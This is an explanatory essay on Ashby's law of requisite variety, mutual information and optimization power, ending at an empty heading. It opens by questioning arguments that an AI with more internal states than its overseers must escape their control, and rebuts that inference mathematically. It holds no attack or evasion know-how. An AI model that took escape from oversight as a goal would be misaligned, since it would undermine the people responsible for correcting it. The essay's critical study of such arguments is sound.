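# State variety, capability and intelligence in arguments about controlling AI

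## What variety means and what Ashby's law says

In cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, the variety of a system is the number of distinguishable states it can be in. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby used this measure to prove that the number of different responses available to a regulator limits how far it can reduce the variety of outcomes. He named this result the law of requisite variety. It became one of the best-known results in the field, and writers on management, design and more recently AI have borrowed it. Some arguments about AI go beyond the law by treating the number of states as a measure of capability or intelligence, and infer that an AI with more states than its overseers must escape their control.

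Comparing a disk with a thermostat shows why that step needs care. A one-terabyte disk holds eight trillion bits, each of which can be 0 or 1, so it can be in any of 2 to the power of eight trillion states. A simple thermostat has two states, heater on and heater off, and it keeps a room near 20 degrees. The disk, full of random bits and lying on a shelf, regulates nothing, because no pattern on it affects the room's temperature or anything else. The number of states therefore doesn't indicate which of the two controls something.

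Ashby's law relates the number of events that could upset some outcome, the number of responses available against them, and the number of outcomes that result. The total number of states inside a machine is not part of the law, so the law itself does not lead to this mistake.

### States and how to count them

Ashby defines a state as any well-defined condition of a system that an observer could recognise if it occurred again. The position of a clock's hands and a stage of pneumonia are both states. The state of a whole often consists of the states of its parts at one moment. Two coins together have four possible states (both heads, both tails, and the two mixed cases), and the state of a marathon is the list of every runner's position.

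Variety is the number of distinguishable elements in a set. The twelve letters c, b, c, a, c, c, a, b, c, b, b, a have a variety of three, since only a, b and c occur. Ashby also uses the word for the base-2 logarithm of that number, in bits, and the context shows which he means. A pack of 52 cards has a variety of 52, or about 5.7 bits. The logarithm is convenient because it lets us add varieties in bits where we would otherwise multiply counts. In one of Ashby's exercises, a farmer can tell eight breeds of chick apart but not their sex, while his wife can tell the sex but not the breed. He distinguishes 3 bits and she distinguishes 1, so together they distinguish 4 bits, or sixteen kinds of chick. Likewise, each extra bit of storage on a disk adds one bit to its variety and doubles its number of states.

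Variety is a property of a set, not of its individual members. Ashby illustrates this with two soldiers held prisoner by different countries, whose wives each receive the message "I am well". One country lets its prisoners choose between "I am well", "I am slightly ill" and "I am seriously ill". The other allows only "I am well", so the message means only that the man is alive. The wives receive different information from the same message because their husbands had different sets of messages to choose from. Likewise, the particular string of random bits on the disk has no variety. The eight trillion bits describe the range of strings that the disk could have held.

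The count also depends on which differences the observer tracks. A two-armed semaphore with eight positions for each arm has 64 combinations, but a distant observer who cannot tell the arms apart can distinguish only 36. A figure for the variety of a brain, a computer or an organisation therefore means little unless someone specifies which differences count.

### States possible and states used

A traffic light has three lamps, each on or off, which makes eight possible combinations. British traffic lights use only four: red, red with amber, green, and amber. Ashby calls this difference between the possible and actual combinations a constraint. Here it reduces the lamps' variety from 3 bits to 2.

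The light is useful partly because it does not show all eight combinations. A driver who sees red can rule out green. If the light used every combination, it would sometimes show red and green together, and no driver could act on that.

"The variety of the traffic light" could mean eight, the number of possible combinations, or four, the number it actually takes. Fischer (2018), in *Transcomputability, (Glanville's corollary of) Ashby's law of requisite variety and epistemic processes*, reports that the cybernetician Ranulph Glanville found two senses in Ashby's usage. Glanville's s-variety is the number of states a system actually takes. His e-variety is the logarithm of that number divided by the logarithm of the number of states possible in principle, which for the traffic light is 2 bits over 3 bits, or two-thirds. The terms are easy to mix up, and the paper itself gives the light's s-variety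 as 3 bits, the figure for all eight combinations, although its definition yields 2. The paper's other terms are safer: potential variety covers the states a system could take in principle, and actual variety covers those it does take.

The disk on the shelf has a potential variety of eight trillion bits. Its actual variety is zero bits while nobody writes to it, because it stays in one state. A program that kept overwriting the disk with random bits would raise its actual variety, but the disk would still not regulate anything.

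### Disturbances, regulators and acceptable outcomes

*An Introduction to Cybernetics* gives an example that, unlike the disk, involves regulation. A thermostat controls the temperature of a water-bath, of the kind that laboratories use to keep samples warm. The outcome of interest is the temperature of the water, and the acceptable outcomes are temperatures between, say, 36 and 37°C. A disturbance is any event that would push the temperature out of that range if nothing acted against it, such as a cold draught, a patch of sunlight or a cold flask lowered into the water. The regulator is whatever responds to disturbances so as to keep the outcome acceptable, here the thermostat with its heater. A response is one of the actions open to the regulator, such as switching the heater on.

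Someone has to specify the set of acceptable outcomes before the question of regulation makes sense, because that set cannot be worked out by counting states. Ashby notes that a cat must keep itself dry and a fish must keep itself wet, and he assumes throughout the book that considerations from outside the theory have already fixed the goal.

Ashby then asks how a buyer should choose between two water-baths. The buyer tests each for a day against similar disturbances and compares the temperature records. One record rises and falls with every draught and cold flask, and the other is nearly flat. The second bath is better, Ashby says, because its record carries no information about what happened to it. Similarly, someone in a room with a good air-conditioner and the blinds drawn cannot tell whether the day outside is getting hotter. On this account, regulation stops the variety of the disturbances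 from reaching the outcome.

The bath must hold the right temperature as well as a steady one. If it stayed at exactly 60°C through every disturbance, its temperature would have the least possible variety, but it would overheat a sample that needed 37°C. The law of requisite variety covers only how narrow the range of outcomes can be, not whether that range is acceptable.

### The table game

Ashby uses a game to find out what limits a regulator. The two players are D, the disturbance, and R, the regulator, and both can see the table below. D picks a row first, and then R, knowing D's choice, picks a column. The letter where the row and column cross is the outcome, and R wins if it is an *a*.

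| D's move | R plays α | R plays β | R plays γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

R can win every time by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. With different answers, R could also force *b* in every round, or *c*, so R has complete control of the outcome. But this control requires all three columns. If R always plays α, the outcomes are *b*, *a* and *c* as D goes through the rows, so D in effect decides the result. If R may use α and β but not γ, R can still get *a* in rows 1 and 2, but row 3 then gives *c* or *b*. With only two columns, R cannot reduce the number of possible outcomes below two.

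In the game, R always learns D's move in time to respond. A real water-bath lacks this advantage. It cannot detect that someone is walking towards it with a cold flask, so its heater comes on only after the water has begun to cool. The law describes how well a regulator could do even with that advantage.

### The law as a count

No letter appears twice in the same column of the table, which means that under any one response, different disturbances give different outcomes. When this condition holds, R cannot reduce the number of outcomes below the number of D's moves divided by the number of R's moves. With $r$ rows and $c$ columns, that minimum is $r/c$, and R may not be able to reach it.

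The proof takes a few lines. Choose any outcome, say *a*. Column α contains *a* at most once, so R can use α to turn at most one of D's moves into *a*. The same is true of every other column. With $c$ columns, therefore, at most $c$ of D's moves can end in *a*, and by the same reasoning at most $c$ can end in *b*, or in any other outcome. All $r$ of D's moves have to end somewhere, so R needs at least $r/c$ outcomes to hold them. (When the division leaves a fraction, the number goes up to the next whole one: three moves against two responses give at least two outcomes, as above.)

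In bits the division becomes a subtraction. Write $V_D$ for the variety of the disturbances, $V_R$ for that of the responses and $V_O$ for that of the outcomes. Then

$$V_O \ge V_D - V_R.$$

Ashby summarizes the law as "only variety can destroy variety". His everyday example is a press photographer who wants negatives of uniform density and sharpness from twenty subjects, all distinct in exposure and distance. The camera then needs at least twenty settings. If it has only five, the negatives will come out in at least four different grades, since 20 divided by 5 is 4. In bits, the subjects have a variety of 4.3 and the camera has 2.3, which leaves at least 2 in the negatives.

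Ashby admits that the law is hardly worth stating in cases like this, but he expected it to be useful for very large systems, where nobody can see the answer by intuition. He also insists that the law does not depend on experiment. It is a theorem about the ways to arrange letters in a rectangle, so no new device or material could overturn it. He proves a parallel result for entropy, which takes into account how often each state occurs. Experiments can supply the table, which records the outcome of each pairing of disturbance and response. Anyone who applies the law to a real regulator therefore has to show that the real table meets the law's condition.

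### When the condition fails

Many tables do not meet it. A second game in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* gives D five moves and R four (α, β, γ and δ), with *a*, *b* and *d* as the possible outcomes. For each of D's moves, the table below lists the answers by which R can reach each outcome:

| D's move | Answers that give *a* | Answers that give *b* | Answers that give *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | γ, δ | α | β |
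| 2 | α, γ | none | β, δ |
| 3 | β, γ, δ | none | α |
| 4 | γ | β, δ | α |
| 5 | β | γ | α, δ |

If R's target is *a*, two responses are enough against all five disturbances. R answers the first four with γ and the fifth with β. If D never played 5, R could play γ every time without looking at D's move, because γ gives *a* against each of the other four. R does worse with other targets. It cannot always force *b*, because no response to move 2 or 3 gives it, and it can never get *c*, which is not among the outcomes.

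Ashby extends the law to cases where a single response can turn up to $k$ disturbances into the same outcome. The minimum number of outcomes then falls from $r/c$ to $r/(kc)$, or by $\log_2 k$ in bits. A regulator therefore needs fewer responses when its environment absorbs more of the disturbances.

People often leave out this allowance when they retell the law. In *The Law of Requisite Variety*, on Principia Cybernetica Web, Francis Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn describe a frequently cited version in which a control system must have at least as much variety as the perturbations it faces, and point out that it does not hold in general. Their counterexample is a bacterium that searches for food and avoids poisons. It copes with an environment that contains many kinds of danger and opportunity using just two actions, increasing or decreasing the rate of its random movements.

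Another common wording, which Fischer gives as the usual statement of the law, is that a controller must have at least as many states as the thing it controls. This wording drops the condition and also changes the quantities being compared. The rows of the table are disturbances, meaning events that would spoil the outcome if nothing were done. They are not all the states the controlled thing can be in, most of which may be harmless. A person who wants to keep a room between 19 and 21 degrees has no reason to match the enormous number of possible arrangements of its air molecules.

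A machine cannot give more distinct responses than it has distinct states, so a thermostat that can only be on or off has at most two responses to whatever happens to the room. Where the condition holds, a machine with few states will therefore regulate poorly against a wide range of disturbances. But a large number of states does not by itself show what a system can do. The disk has more states than any regulator of a room could use, and none of them is a response to anything.

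## Why variety limits regulation but does not produce it

Ashby's law sets a minimum for the variety of outcomes, and a regulator with more responses has a lower minimum. How close a regulator comes to its minimum depends on whether its responses fit the disturbances, which the number of responses does not measure. Mutual information, a measure from information theory (the mathematics of communication), describes how closely two things go together. Writing the law in terms of mutual information shows exactly where a regulator's variety enters it.

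### A dial with eight positions

Imagine a dial with eight positions, 0 to 7, arranged in a circle. The pointer should stay at 0. In each round a disturbance $D$ pushes it forward by some number of places from 0 to 7, all equally likely. A regulator then turns it back by $R$ places, also from 0 to 7. The outcome $E$ is the position where the pointer stops:

$$E = D - R \pmod 8.$$

"Mod 8" means the count wraps around the circle, so one place back from 0 is 7. A push of 2 followed by a turn of 5 leaves the pointer at 5, but only 0 is acceptable.

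Ashby's law applies to the dial because, under any one response, the eight possible pushes lead to eight different positions. A regulator with only two responses therefore cannot confine the pointer to fewer than four positions. With all eight responses, it is possible to hold the pointer at one position.

### Entropy and mutual information

The count of eight pushes takes no account of how often each one occurs. Entropy does. For a quantity $D$ whose possible values $d$ occur with probabilities $p(d)$, it is

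$$H(D) = \sum_d p(d)\,\log_2 \frac{1}{p(d)}.$$

Entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain someone is about a value before learning it. Eight equally likely pushes have an entropy of 3 bits, the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify one of them. If a push of 0 came half the time and the other seven pushes shared the remaining half equally, the variety would still be 3 bits, because there would still be eight possible pushes. The entropy would fall to about 2.4 bits, because anyone who guessed 0 would be right half the time. Entropy equals variety in bits when all the values are equally likely, and is smaller otherwise.

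The conditional entropy $H(D|R)$ is the uncertainty about the push that remains, on average, for someone who has seen the regulator's response. Take a regulator with a poor sensor, which detects only whether the push was even or odd and then turns the pointer back by a random number of the same kind. Anyone who saw a response of 6 could rule out the four odd pushes. Four even ones would remain, and so would 2 bits of uncertainty. The mutual information is the amount by which the uncertainty has dropped:

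$$I(D;R) = H(D) - H(D|R),$$

which here is 3 − 2 = 1 bit. It is zero when the response has nothing to do with the push.

Mutual information is symmetric, so it also equals $H(R) - H(R|D)$, where $H(R|D)$ is the uncertainty about the response that remains once the push is known. The regulator with the poor sensor uses all eight responses equally often, so $H(R)$ is 3 bits. For any given push it chooses at random among four of them, so $H(R|D)$ is 2 bits and the difference is again 1 bit.

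### The law in terms of information

Three steps lead from these definitions to the law. First, seeing the response cannot, on average, make anyone more uncertain about the outcome, so

$$H(E) \ge H(E|R).$$

Second, once we know the response, the push and the outcome determine each other. If the regulator turned the pointer back 3 places and it stopped at 2, the push must have been 5. Any uncertainty about one is then equal to the uncertainty about the other:

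$$H(E|R) = H(D|R).$$

This step relies on the law's condition that a given response produces different outcomes against different pushes. Otherwise, someone could be sure of the outcome but unsure of the push, and the equality would fail.

The last step uses the definition of mutual information to replace $H(D|R)$ with $H(D) - I(D;R)$. Together the steps give

$$H(E) \ge H(D) - I(D;R).$$

Under the condition, a regulator can lower the uncertainty of the outcome by at most $I(D;R)$, the number of bits its responses share with the disturbances. Its variety limits this reduction indirectly, because $I(D;R)$ cannot exceed $H(R)$, which cannot exceed the base-2 logarithm of the number of responses. Variety therefore sets an upper limit on the mutual information, but the actual value can be anywhere below it.

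Ashby had already worked this out in 1956. His entropy version of the law, in modern notation, is $H(E) \ge H(D) + H(R|D) - H(R)$. The last two terms sum to minus the mutual information, so the two formulas are the same. He also pointed out that the lower bound is smallest when $H(R|D)$ is zero, meaning that the disturbance fully determines the response. This is the only case in which the formula reduces to the familiar subtraction of the regulator's variety from the disturbance's.

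Later writers often keep only this best case. *Core and Periphery as Closed-System Precepts for Engineering General Intelligence* (Cody, Shadab and colleagues, 2022) defines the law through the minimum variety of outcomes, which it gives as the environment's input variety minus the regulator's output variety, or zero if that is negative. This correctly states what is possible wherever the law's condition holds. But it omits the term for the regulator's randomness, which distinguishes a good regulator from a useless one with the same number of responses.

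The table compares such regulators on the dial. Its last column gives the share of rounds in which the pointer ends at 0, and the other figures are in bits.

| Rule for the response | $H(R)$ | $I(D;R)$ | $H(E)$ | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the push: $R = D$ | 3 | 3 | 0 | 100% |
| Random, ignoring the push | 3 | 0 | 3 | 12.5% |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 12.5% |
| Random, but even or odd like the push | 3 | 1 | 2 | 25% |
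| 0 for pushes 0–3, 4 for pushes 4–7 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 25% |
| $R = 3D$ mod 8 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 25% |
| $R = D - 1$ mod 8 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0% |

### Responding at random

The random regulator in the second row uses all eight responses equally often, so it has as much variety as the dial allows. For any push, exactly one response returns the pointer to 0, and the random regulator picks it one time in eight. A regulator that never moves the pointer succeeds just as often, whenever the push is 0, so the random regulator's seven additional responses do not improve its success rate.

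The size and complexity of the source of the random responses make no difference. Let $S$ be the internal state of some machine, with as many possible values as we like, and let the machine's response depend on $S$ alone. If $S$ is independent of the push, so is the response, and the mutual information is zero. The inequality then gives $H(E) \ge H(D)$, so the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance. The disk of random bits from the previous section could supply responses, three bits at a time, for about 2.7 trillion rounds, with a success rate of 12.5%.

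The argument generalizes to machines whose states depend partly on their surroundings. A response $R$ that depends only on the state $S$ cannot share more information with the disturbance $D$ than $S$ does. This is the data-processing inequality, $I(D;R) \le I(D;S)$. Extra internal states therefore help a regulator only if they come to reflect the disturbances, for example because a sensor sets them.

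The copying regulator and the random one both use each response an eighth of the time, so logs of their responses would have the same statistics. You can tell them apart only by comparing the responses with the pushes or with the pointer. The systems scientist Stuart Umpleby blurs this difference in a definition that appears on Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Requisite Variety*. By his definition, a system's "ability to reduce variety in its environment" grows with the variety inside it. This is Ashby's law if "ability" means an upper limit and the variety is that of the responses. As a prediction about which systems regulate better, it is false of the random regulator.

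### Where the information gets lost

A regulator's mutual information can be low because it detects too little or because it can do too little. Ashby's examples of poor detection include a driver who cannot see clearly through a rain-covered windscreen, and his examples of limited action include a stuck rudder and a man who has lost an arm. The dial example includes both limits. The regulator with the poor sensor has all eight responses but only 1 bit of information about the push. The regulator in the fifth row detects the push exactly but can respond only with 0 or 4. Both succeed 25% of the time and leave the outcome with 2 bits of entropy, the least possible with 1 bit of mutual information.

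The regulator with two responses also does twice as well as the random regulator with eight. In the dial example, this is the clearest counterexample to the idea that more variety means better control.

Ashby argued that a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a channel carrying information from the disturbance to the response. In one of his exercises, an insect has an optic nerve with a hundred fibres, each carrying 20 bits a second, and faces ten dangers that may or may not be present in any second. The nerve can carry 2,000 bits a second and the dangers amount to at most 10, so the law of requisite variety allows a complete defence. Whether the insect defends itself also depends on what it does when a danger appears.

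Regulators that work by correcting errors, like the thermostat in Ashby's water-bath, are further limited because they need some error to respond to. If the thermostat held the temperature perfectly steady, the temperature would carry no information about a cold flask, and the thermostat could not respond to it.

### Full information and the wrong answers

The rule $R = 3D$ turns the pushes 0 to 7 into the responses 0, 3, 6, 1, 4, 7, 2 and 5. These are all different, so each response identifies the push exactly. The mutual information is 3 bits, the maximum possible, and the law allows an outcome with no uncertainty. But the pointer stops at 0, 6, 4, 2, 0, 6, 4 and 2. It reaches the target only for pushes of 0 and 4, the same 25% as the regulator with two responses.

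Each response contains all the information about the push. A second device could recover the push by multiplying the response by 3, since 3 × 3 is 9, which is 1 on a dial of eight. But the dial subtracts the response without that multiplication, so the information does not help control the pointer.

The shortfall has an exact size. Under the law's condition,

$$H(E) = H(D) - I(D;R) + I(E;R),$$

because the first step of the derivation discards exactly $I(E;R)$, the information that the outcome carries about the response. With $R = 3D$ this is 2 bits. A pointer at 6, for example, shows that the response was 3 or 7. The regulator has removed all the uncertainty that came from the push and put some of its own back in. When the copying regulator has finished, the pointer gives no clue to what it did.

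A more extreme case comes from a game in *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, an explanatory post on the theory of control. A computer picks a random string of five binary digits, and the player then enters a string. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise it outputs its own string. The aim is to make the output as predictable as possible. A player who sees the computer's string and copies it reduces the entropy of the output from 5 bits to zero. Another player also sees the string but always flips every digit, entering 10011 for 01100. That player's entries carry all 5 bits of information about the computer's string, but the output still has 5 bits of entropy. A player who always enters 11111 without looking does slightly better, reducing the entropy to 4.94 bits.

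### Steady at the wrong value

The rule $R = D - 1$ always leaves the pointer at 1, so the regulator never succeeds. The outcome still has zero entropy, as it does under the copying rule, and reveals nothing about the disturbance. The regulator is therefore perfect by Ashby's test of the two water-baths, which compares how much their temperature records reveal about what happened to them.

Entropy depends only on how often each outcome occurs, so it would stay the same if we renumbered the positions, and it cannot show that a regulator is holding the pointer at the wrong one. Each of the eight rules of the form $R = D - t$ holds the pointer at a different position $t$, and the law does not distinguish between them. A regulator that leaves less entropy can even succeed less often. The regulator with two responses leaves 2 bits of uncertainty and reaches the target a quarter of the time, while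 the one that holds the pointer at the wrong position leaves none and never reaches the target.

Ashby added a controller, $C$, to set the regulator's target. If $C$ sets the target at $t$, the regulator responds with $D - t$, and $C$ has complete control over the outcome whatever the disturbances. The regulator that holds the pointer at 1 would suit a controller whose target was 1, and would need only a fixed correction of one place to suit one whose target was 0. No fixed correction would help the random regulator, which would still succeed 12.5% of the time.

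A regulator can hold an outcome at its target only if it can hold the outcome constant. Reliably hitting a single target implies zero outcome entropy, but entropy is also zero when the outcome is always the same wrong one. Measures such as optimization power take the goal into account by counting how few outcomes would be at least as good as the one achieved.

### What one bit can buy

The derivation so far assumes the law's condition, which many real systems do not meet. In some, the environment itself absorbs disturbances, and in others it makes them worse. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (Touchette and Lloyd, 2000) gives a version of the law that covers both cases and compares two kinds of regulator. An open-loop regulator, like a hand brake, acts without information about the system's state. A closed-loop regulator detects the state and responds to it.

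Ashby had drawn a similar contrast between a tortoise, whose shell blocks blows of every kind, and a fencer without armour, who has to watch each thrust to parry it. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* contrasts earplugs with noise-cancelling headphones. Earplugs muffle any sound, while the headphones pick up the incoming sound and play its inverse, so their output has to carry information about that sound.

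Let $D$ now stand for the state of the system before the regulator acts, and $E$ for its state afterwards. Let $B$ be the largest drop in entropy that any open-loop regulator could achieve, from any initial distribution of states. Touchette and Lloyd proved that

$$H(D) - H(E) \le B + I(D;R).$$

Each bit of information that a regulator gathers therefore raises the limit on how much entropy it can remove by one bit.

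Touchette and Lloyd gave a second proof in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004). In the rounds where a closed-loop regulator gives one particular response, it acts like an open-loop regulator that always gives that response, but it starts from a narrower range of states. It therefore removes at most $B$ bits from the uncertainty within that range. Averaging over all the responses gives $H(E|R) \ge H(D|R) - B$. Since $H(E) \ge H(E|R)$ and $H(D|R) = H(D) - I(D;R)$, it follows that $H(E) \ge H(D) - I(D;R) - B$.

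On the dial, $B$ is zero because a fixed turn moves every position by the same amount and leaves the uncertainty unchanged. The bound then reduces to the earlier inequality. Where the environment absorbs disturbances, $B$ is positive. *Proof Explained*, the sequel to the post with the string game, gives the extreme case of a system that sends every string to 00000 whatever the player does. Entropy falls by up to 5 bits, and the player causes none of the reduction. A steady outcome is evidence of an informed regulator only to the extent that it is steadier than an uninformed regulator could have made it.

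The same post explains why $B$ has to cover every initial distribution and not just the actual one. Suppose that a correct guess resets a system to 00000 and a wrong one scrambles it. From a moderately uncertain start, an uninformed player mostly guesses wrong and leaves the system more uncertain than before, so the best reduction in uncertainty without information may be negative. A player who sees the whole state removes all the uncertainty and uses exactly that much information. If $B$ were that negative number, the bound would be smaller than the reduction this player achieved.

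Touchette and Lloyd also proved that an open-loop regulator's best fixed response always removes at least as much entropy as choosing responses at random. This extends the argument about random systems to cases where the law's condition fails. On the dial, random and fixed responses did equally well only because the pushes were equally likely. If a push of 0 came half the time, a regulator that always responded with 0 would succeed in half the rounds and leave 2.4 bits of entropy. The random regulator would still succeed 12.5% of the time, and the pointer's entropy would rise to 3 bits.

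Their simplest example has a single binary digit, which the regulator can leave alone or flip. Without information it cannot reduce the uncertainty. With a perfect sensor it can set the digit to 0 every time, by flipping it whenever it is 1. If the sensor is wrong in 10% of rounds and the digit is equally likely to start as 0 or 1, the digit ends as 0 in 90% of rounds. The sensor then provides 0.53 bits of information, and the regulator removes 0.53 bits of entropy, the most the bound allows. If the sensor is wrong every time, both figures rise to 1 bit, because a sensor that is always wrong is as informative as one that is always right. By Touchette and Lloyd's criterion this regulator is optimal, even though it sets the digit to 1 in every round. They had written in 2000 that controlling a system "requires more than limiting its entropy".

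In a chaotic system, a regulator needs information just to keep uncertainty from growing. The logistic map is a standard example. Each value $x$ between 0 and 1 leads to a next value $a\,x(1-x)$, and for suitable settings of $a$ a tiny uncertainty about $x$ grows at every step. Touchette and Lloyd considered a regulator that can make only small changes to $a$, each of which increases the uncertainty by at least $\lambda$ bits. Here $B$ is negative, and the regulator must gather at least $\lambda$ bits per step to offset that growth. In their simulation, with $a$ at about 3.78, a regulator held $x$ close to 0.7355 from step 50 to step 150. The irregular swings returned as soon as they switched it off.

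Touchette and Lloyd also likened a feedback regulator to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that sorts gas molecules by watching them. *Do-Divergence* calculates how much information the demon needs when the gas is in two connected containers. A demon that acts without regard to the molecules leaves them spread across both. To move all $n$ molecules into one container, its actions must share at least $n$ bits of information with the state of the gas. Delvenne and Sandberg later extended Touchette and Lloyd's analysis beyond entropy to a broader class of cost functions, according to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021).

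The bound limits the total reduction in entropy, but a particular bit of information may remove much less or much more than one bit of entropy. In the string game, a player who sees the first digit can reduce the output's entropy only to 4.85 bits, and one who sees four digits can reduce it to 2.83. Seeing the fifth digit removes the rest, which is most of the entropy, because the player gets nothing for a string that is nearly right.

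### More actions and blind choices

Years before Touchette and Lloyd, writers on cybernetics had argued that a larger range of actions makes a blind choice worse. Joslyn's *Law of Requisite Constraint* (1992) argued that a system with nothing to rule out wrong actions would have to try them blindly, and would be less likely to succeed the more kinds of disturbance it faced. In *The Law of Requisite Knowledge* (Principia Cybernetica Web, 1993), Heylighen and Joslyn made this a companion to Ashby's law. A control system must have the right action available and must also "know" which one to select. They use the word broadly, so a thermostat's knowledge is the wiring that connects "too cold" to "heat", and an organism's may be in its genes.

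They measure ignorance by $H(R|D)$, the randomness of the response given the disturbance, and add it to the law. They say this term was only implicit in Ashby's version, but his entropy formula includes it explicitly. They also treat $H(R|D) = 0$ as complete knowledge, yet it is zero for the rule $R = 3D$, which gets the answer wrong three times out of four. Their verbal definition, a mapping from each disturbance to the *appropriate* action, does exclude that rule.

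The claim about blind choice holds in its original case, where each of $n$ equally likely disturbances needs its own response. A random choice among the $n$ responses then succeeds one time in $n$, and certain success takes $\log_2 n$ bits of information. With a thousand disturbances, the success rate is 0.1%, and certain success takes about 10 bits. If only the number of responses grows, the result depends on what the new responses do. Suppose the dial's regulator gained eight more responses that never brought the pointer to 0. A random choice among all sixteen would succeed 6.25% of the time, half as often as before. If the new responses duplicated the old ones, the rate would stay at 12.5%. Adding a single button that always reset the pointer to 0 would raise it.

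Joslyn went further and concluded that a viable system needs an intermediate amount of variety, since too much would leave it without enough knowledge of its environment. The dial example does not support this upper limit. The copying regulator would hold the pointer at 0 even with a million extra responses, because it would never use them.

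## Optimization power and intelligence as measures of selection

Ashby applied his law to human intelligence in *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (1958). He treated intelligence tests as measuring "the power of appropriate selection". A test question allows many answers, and the candidate has to pick the right one, much as a regulator has to pick the response that suits the disturbance. Ashby concluded that a person's intelligence cannot exceed their capacity as a transducer. A transducer is anything that turns inputs into outputs, such as a microphone, and its capacity is the most bits of information its outputs can carry about its inputs.

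### Ashby's ceiling on intelligence

On a test of 60 questions, each with eight equally likely answers, picking the right answer to one question takes 3 bits of information, so a perfect score takes 180 bits. A candidate who has time to read only half the questions can use at most 90 bits from the question paper in her answers. She can get those 30 questions right and expect to guess about four of the others, but she cannot reliably get all 60.

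Having more than the minimum capacity doesn't guarantee marks. A candidate who solves every question but always marks the option after the right one carries all 180 bits and scores zero, like the regulator that always held the dial at 1.

Ashby's paper also relates the law to Claude Shannon's theorem about correcting errors on a noisy line. If a line sends 1,000 binary digits a second and flips one in a hundred at random, the receiver is left with about 81 bits of uncertainty per second. A second channel carrying corrections needs at least that capacity to remove all of the uncertainty. A regulator is like the correction channel, with disturbances in place of flipped digits. Even with ten times the required capacity, the correction channel would remove no errors if it carried only noise.

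For a single response, the chain of limits runs

$$\text{appropriate selection} \;\le\; \text{capacity as a transducer} \;\le\; \log_2(\text{number of internal states}).$$

Treating the number of states as a measure of intelligence treats both of these upper bounds as exact values. The disk on the shelf would then be assigned a capacity of eight trillion bits, although its actual capacity is zero.

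Umpleby makes a similar substitution in a definition on Principia Cybernetica Web. The definition starts with the claim that the available information limits the amount of appropriate selection, but Umpleby then states that a system's ability to regulate grows with its variety.

### Ranking the outcomes

To measure how much selection has taken place, someone has to specify which outcomes are better than which. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, proposed a way of doing this in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). List the possible outcomes in order of preference, and find the share of them that are at least as good as the one achieved. Optimization power is the base-2 logarithm of one over that share. If $k$ of $n$ equally likely outcomes are at least as good as the outcome $x$, then

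$$OP(x) = -\log_2 \frac{k}{n}.$$

With eight outcomes, the best scores 3 bits, the second best 2, the fourth best 1 and the worst 0. If only one in a million outcomes is at least as good as the one achieved, the score is about 20 bits. Yudkowsky used a logarithm because this share quickly becomes tiny as outcomes improve. For example, someone who shuffled the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion attempts to get a play as good as one of Shakespeare's.

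When outcomes are not equally likely, the share becomes the probability of doing at least this well if nothing were steering the outcome. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) calculates this from a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent did not act. A score of 2 bits then means that the default chance of doing at least as well was one in four. The same post scores an action by averaging over the outcomes it might lead to.

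Unlike entropy, this score distinguishes the regulators of the dial. Only position 0 is acceptable, so stopping there scores 3 bits. The other seven positions tie for last and score 0, because all eight positions are at least as good as any of them. The copying regulator therefore averages 3 bits and the regulator that always stops the pointer at 1 averages 0, although both leave an outcome with no entropy. The regulator with only two responses averages 0.75 bits, and the random regulator, which has eight, averages 0.375.

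### What a random choice scores

The random regulator scores above zero because it is sometimes lucky and the measure has no negative values to offset its luck. Its average is higher when all the outcomes have different ranks. A random pick from eight ranked outcomes is equally likely to be best, second best and so on down to worst, so its average score is

$$\frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=1}^{8}\log_2\frac{8}{k} = 3 - \frac{\log_2 8!}{8} \approx 1.09 \text{ bits.}$$

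With $n$ outcomes, the average is $\log_2 n - \frac{1}{n}\log_2 n!$. It rises with $n$ but never reaches $1/\ln 2$, or about 1.44 bits. This bound follows from the series $e^n = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} n^k/k!$. All the terms are positive, so $e^n$ is greater than the single term $n^n/n!$. Rearranging gives $n! > (n/e)^n$, so $\frac{1}{n}\log_2 n! > \log_2 n - \log_2 e$. The average is therefore less than $\log_2 e = 1/\ln 2$.

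A perfect selector scores $\log_2 n$, which has no upper limit:

| Number of ranked outcomes | Random pick, average bits | Perfect selector, bits |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.09 | 3 |
| 64 | 1.38 | 6 |
| 1,024 | 1.44 | 10 |
| 1,048,576 | 1.44 | 20 |

Increasing the number of outcomes from eight to a million adds 17 bits to the perfect selector's score and about a third of a bit to the random selector's average score. As with the dial, the size of the machine making the random pick doesn't affect that average.

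Single scores are less reliable than averages, since a random pick from a million outcomes will score at least 10 bits about one time in a thousand. Totals can also mislead, because even a random agent accumulates bits over many rounds. Over 100 rounds with eight outcomes each, it scores about 109 bits, compared with 300 for perfect selection. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* noticed a similar problem, that a puzzle-solving machine seems to become more powerful each time someone runs it, and suggested dividing by the number of runs. With eight outcomes per round, the resulting average still has to be compared with the random agent's 1.09 bits rather than with zero.

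Random choice becomes powerful when something compares the results and keeps the best. With a very large number of outcomes, the best of $N$ random picks has an average score of

$$\frac{1}{\ln 2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{N}\right) \text{ bits.}$$

One pick gives 1.44 bits, a thousand picks give 10.8, and a million give 20.8. Each doubling of the number of picks adds about 1 bit. Selection happens by comparing results, which needs only enough memory to hold the best result so far and its rank. Natural selection works similarly, through random mutations and a test of which organisms leave more offspring.

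The formula for optimization power includes neither the number of picks nor the machine's memory. A commenter in the discussion *How to measure optimisation power* argued that the measure accounts for memory and computing time implicitly, because a program with too little memory to finish its calculations achieves nothing. Too little memory does lower the score, and memory beyond what the task needs doesn't raise it. But a program that can't finish would score whatever the default outcome is worth, which need not be zero.

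### What the score depends on

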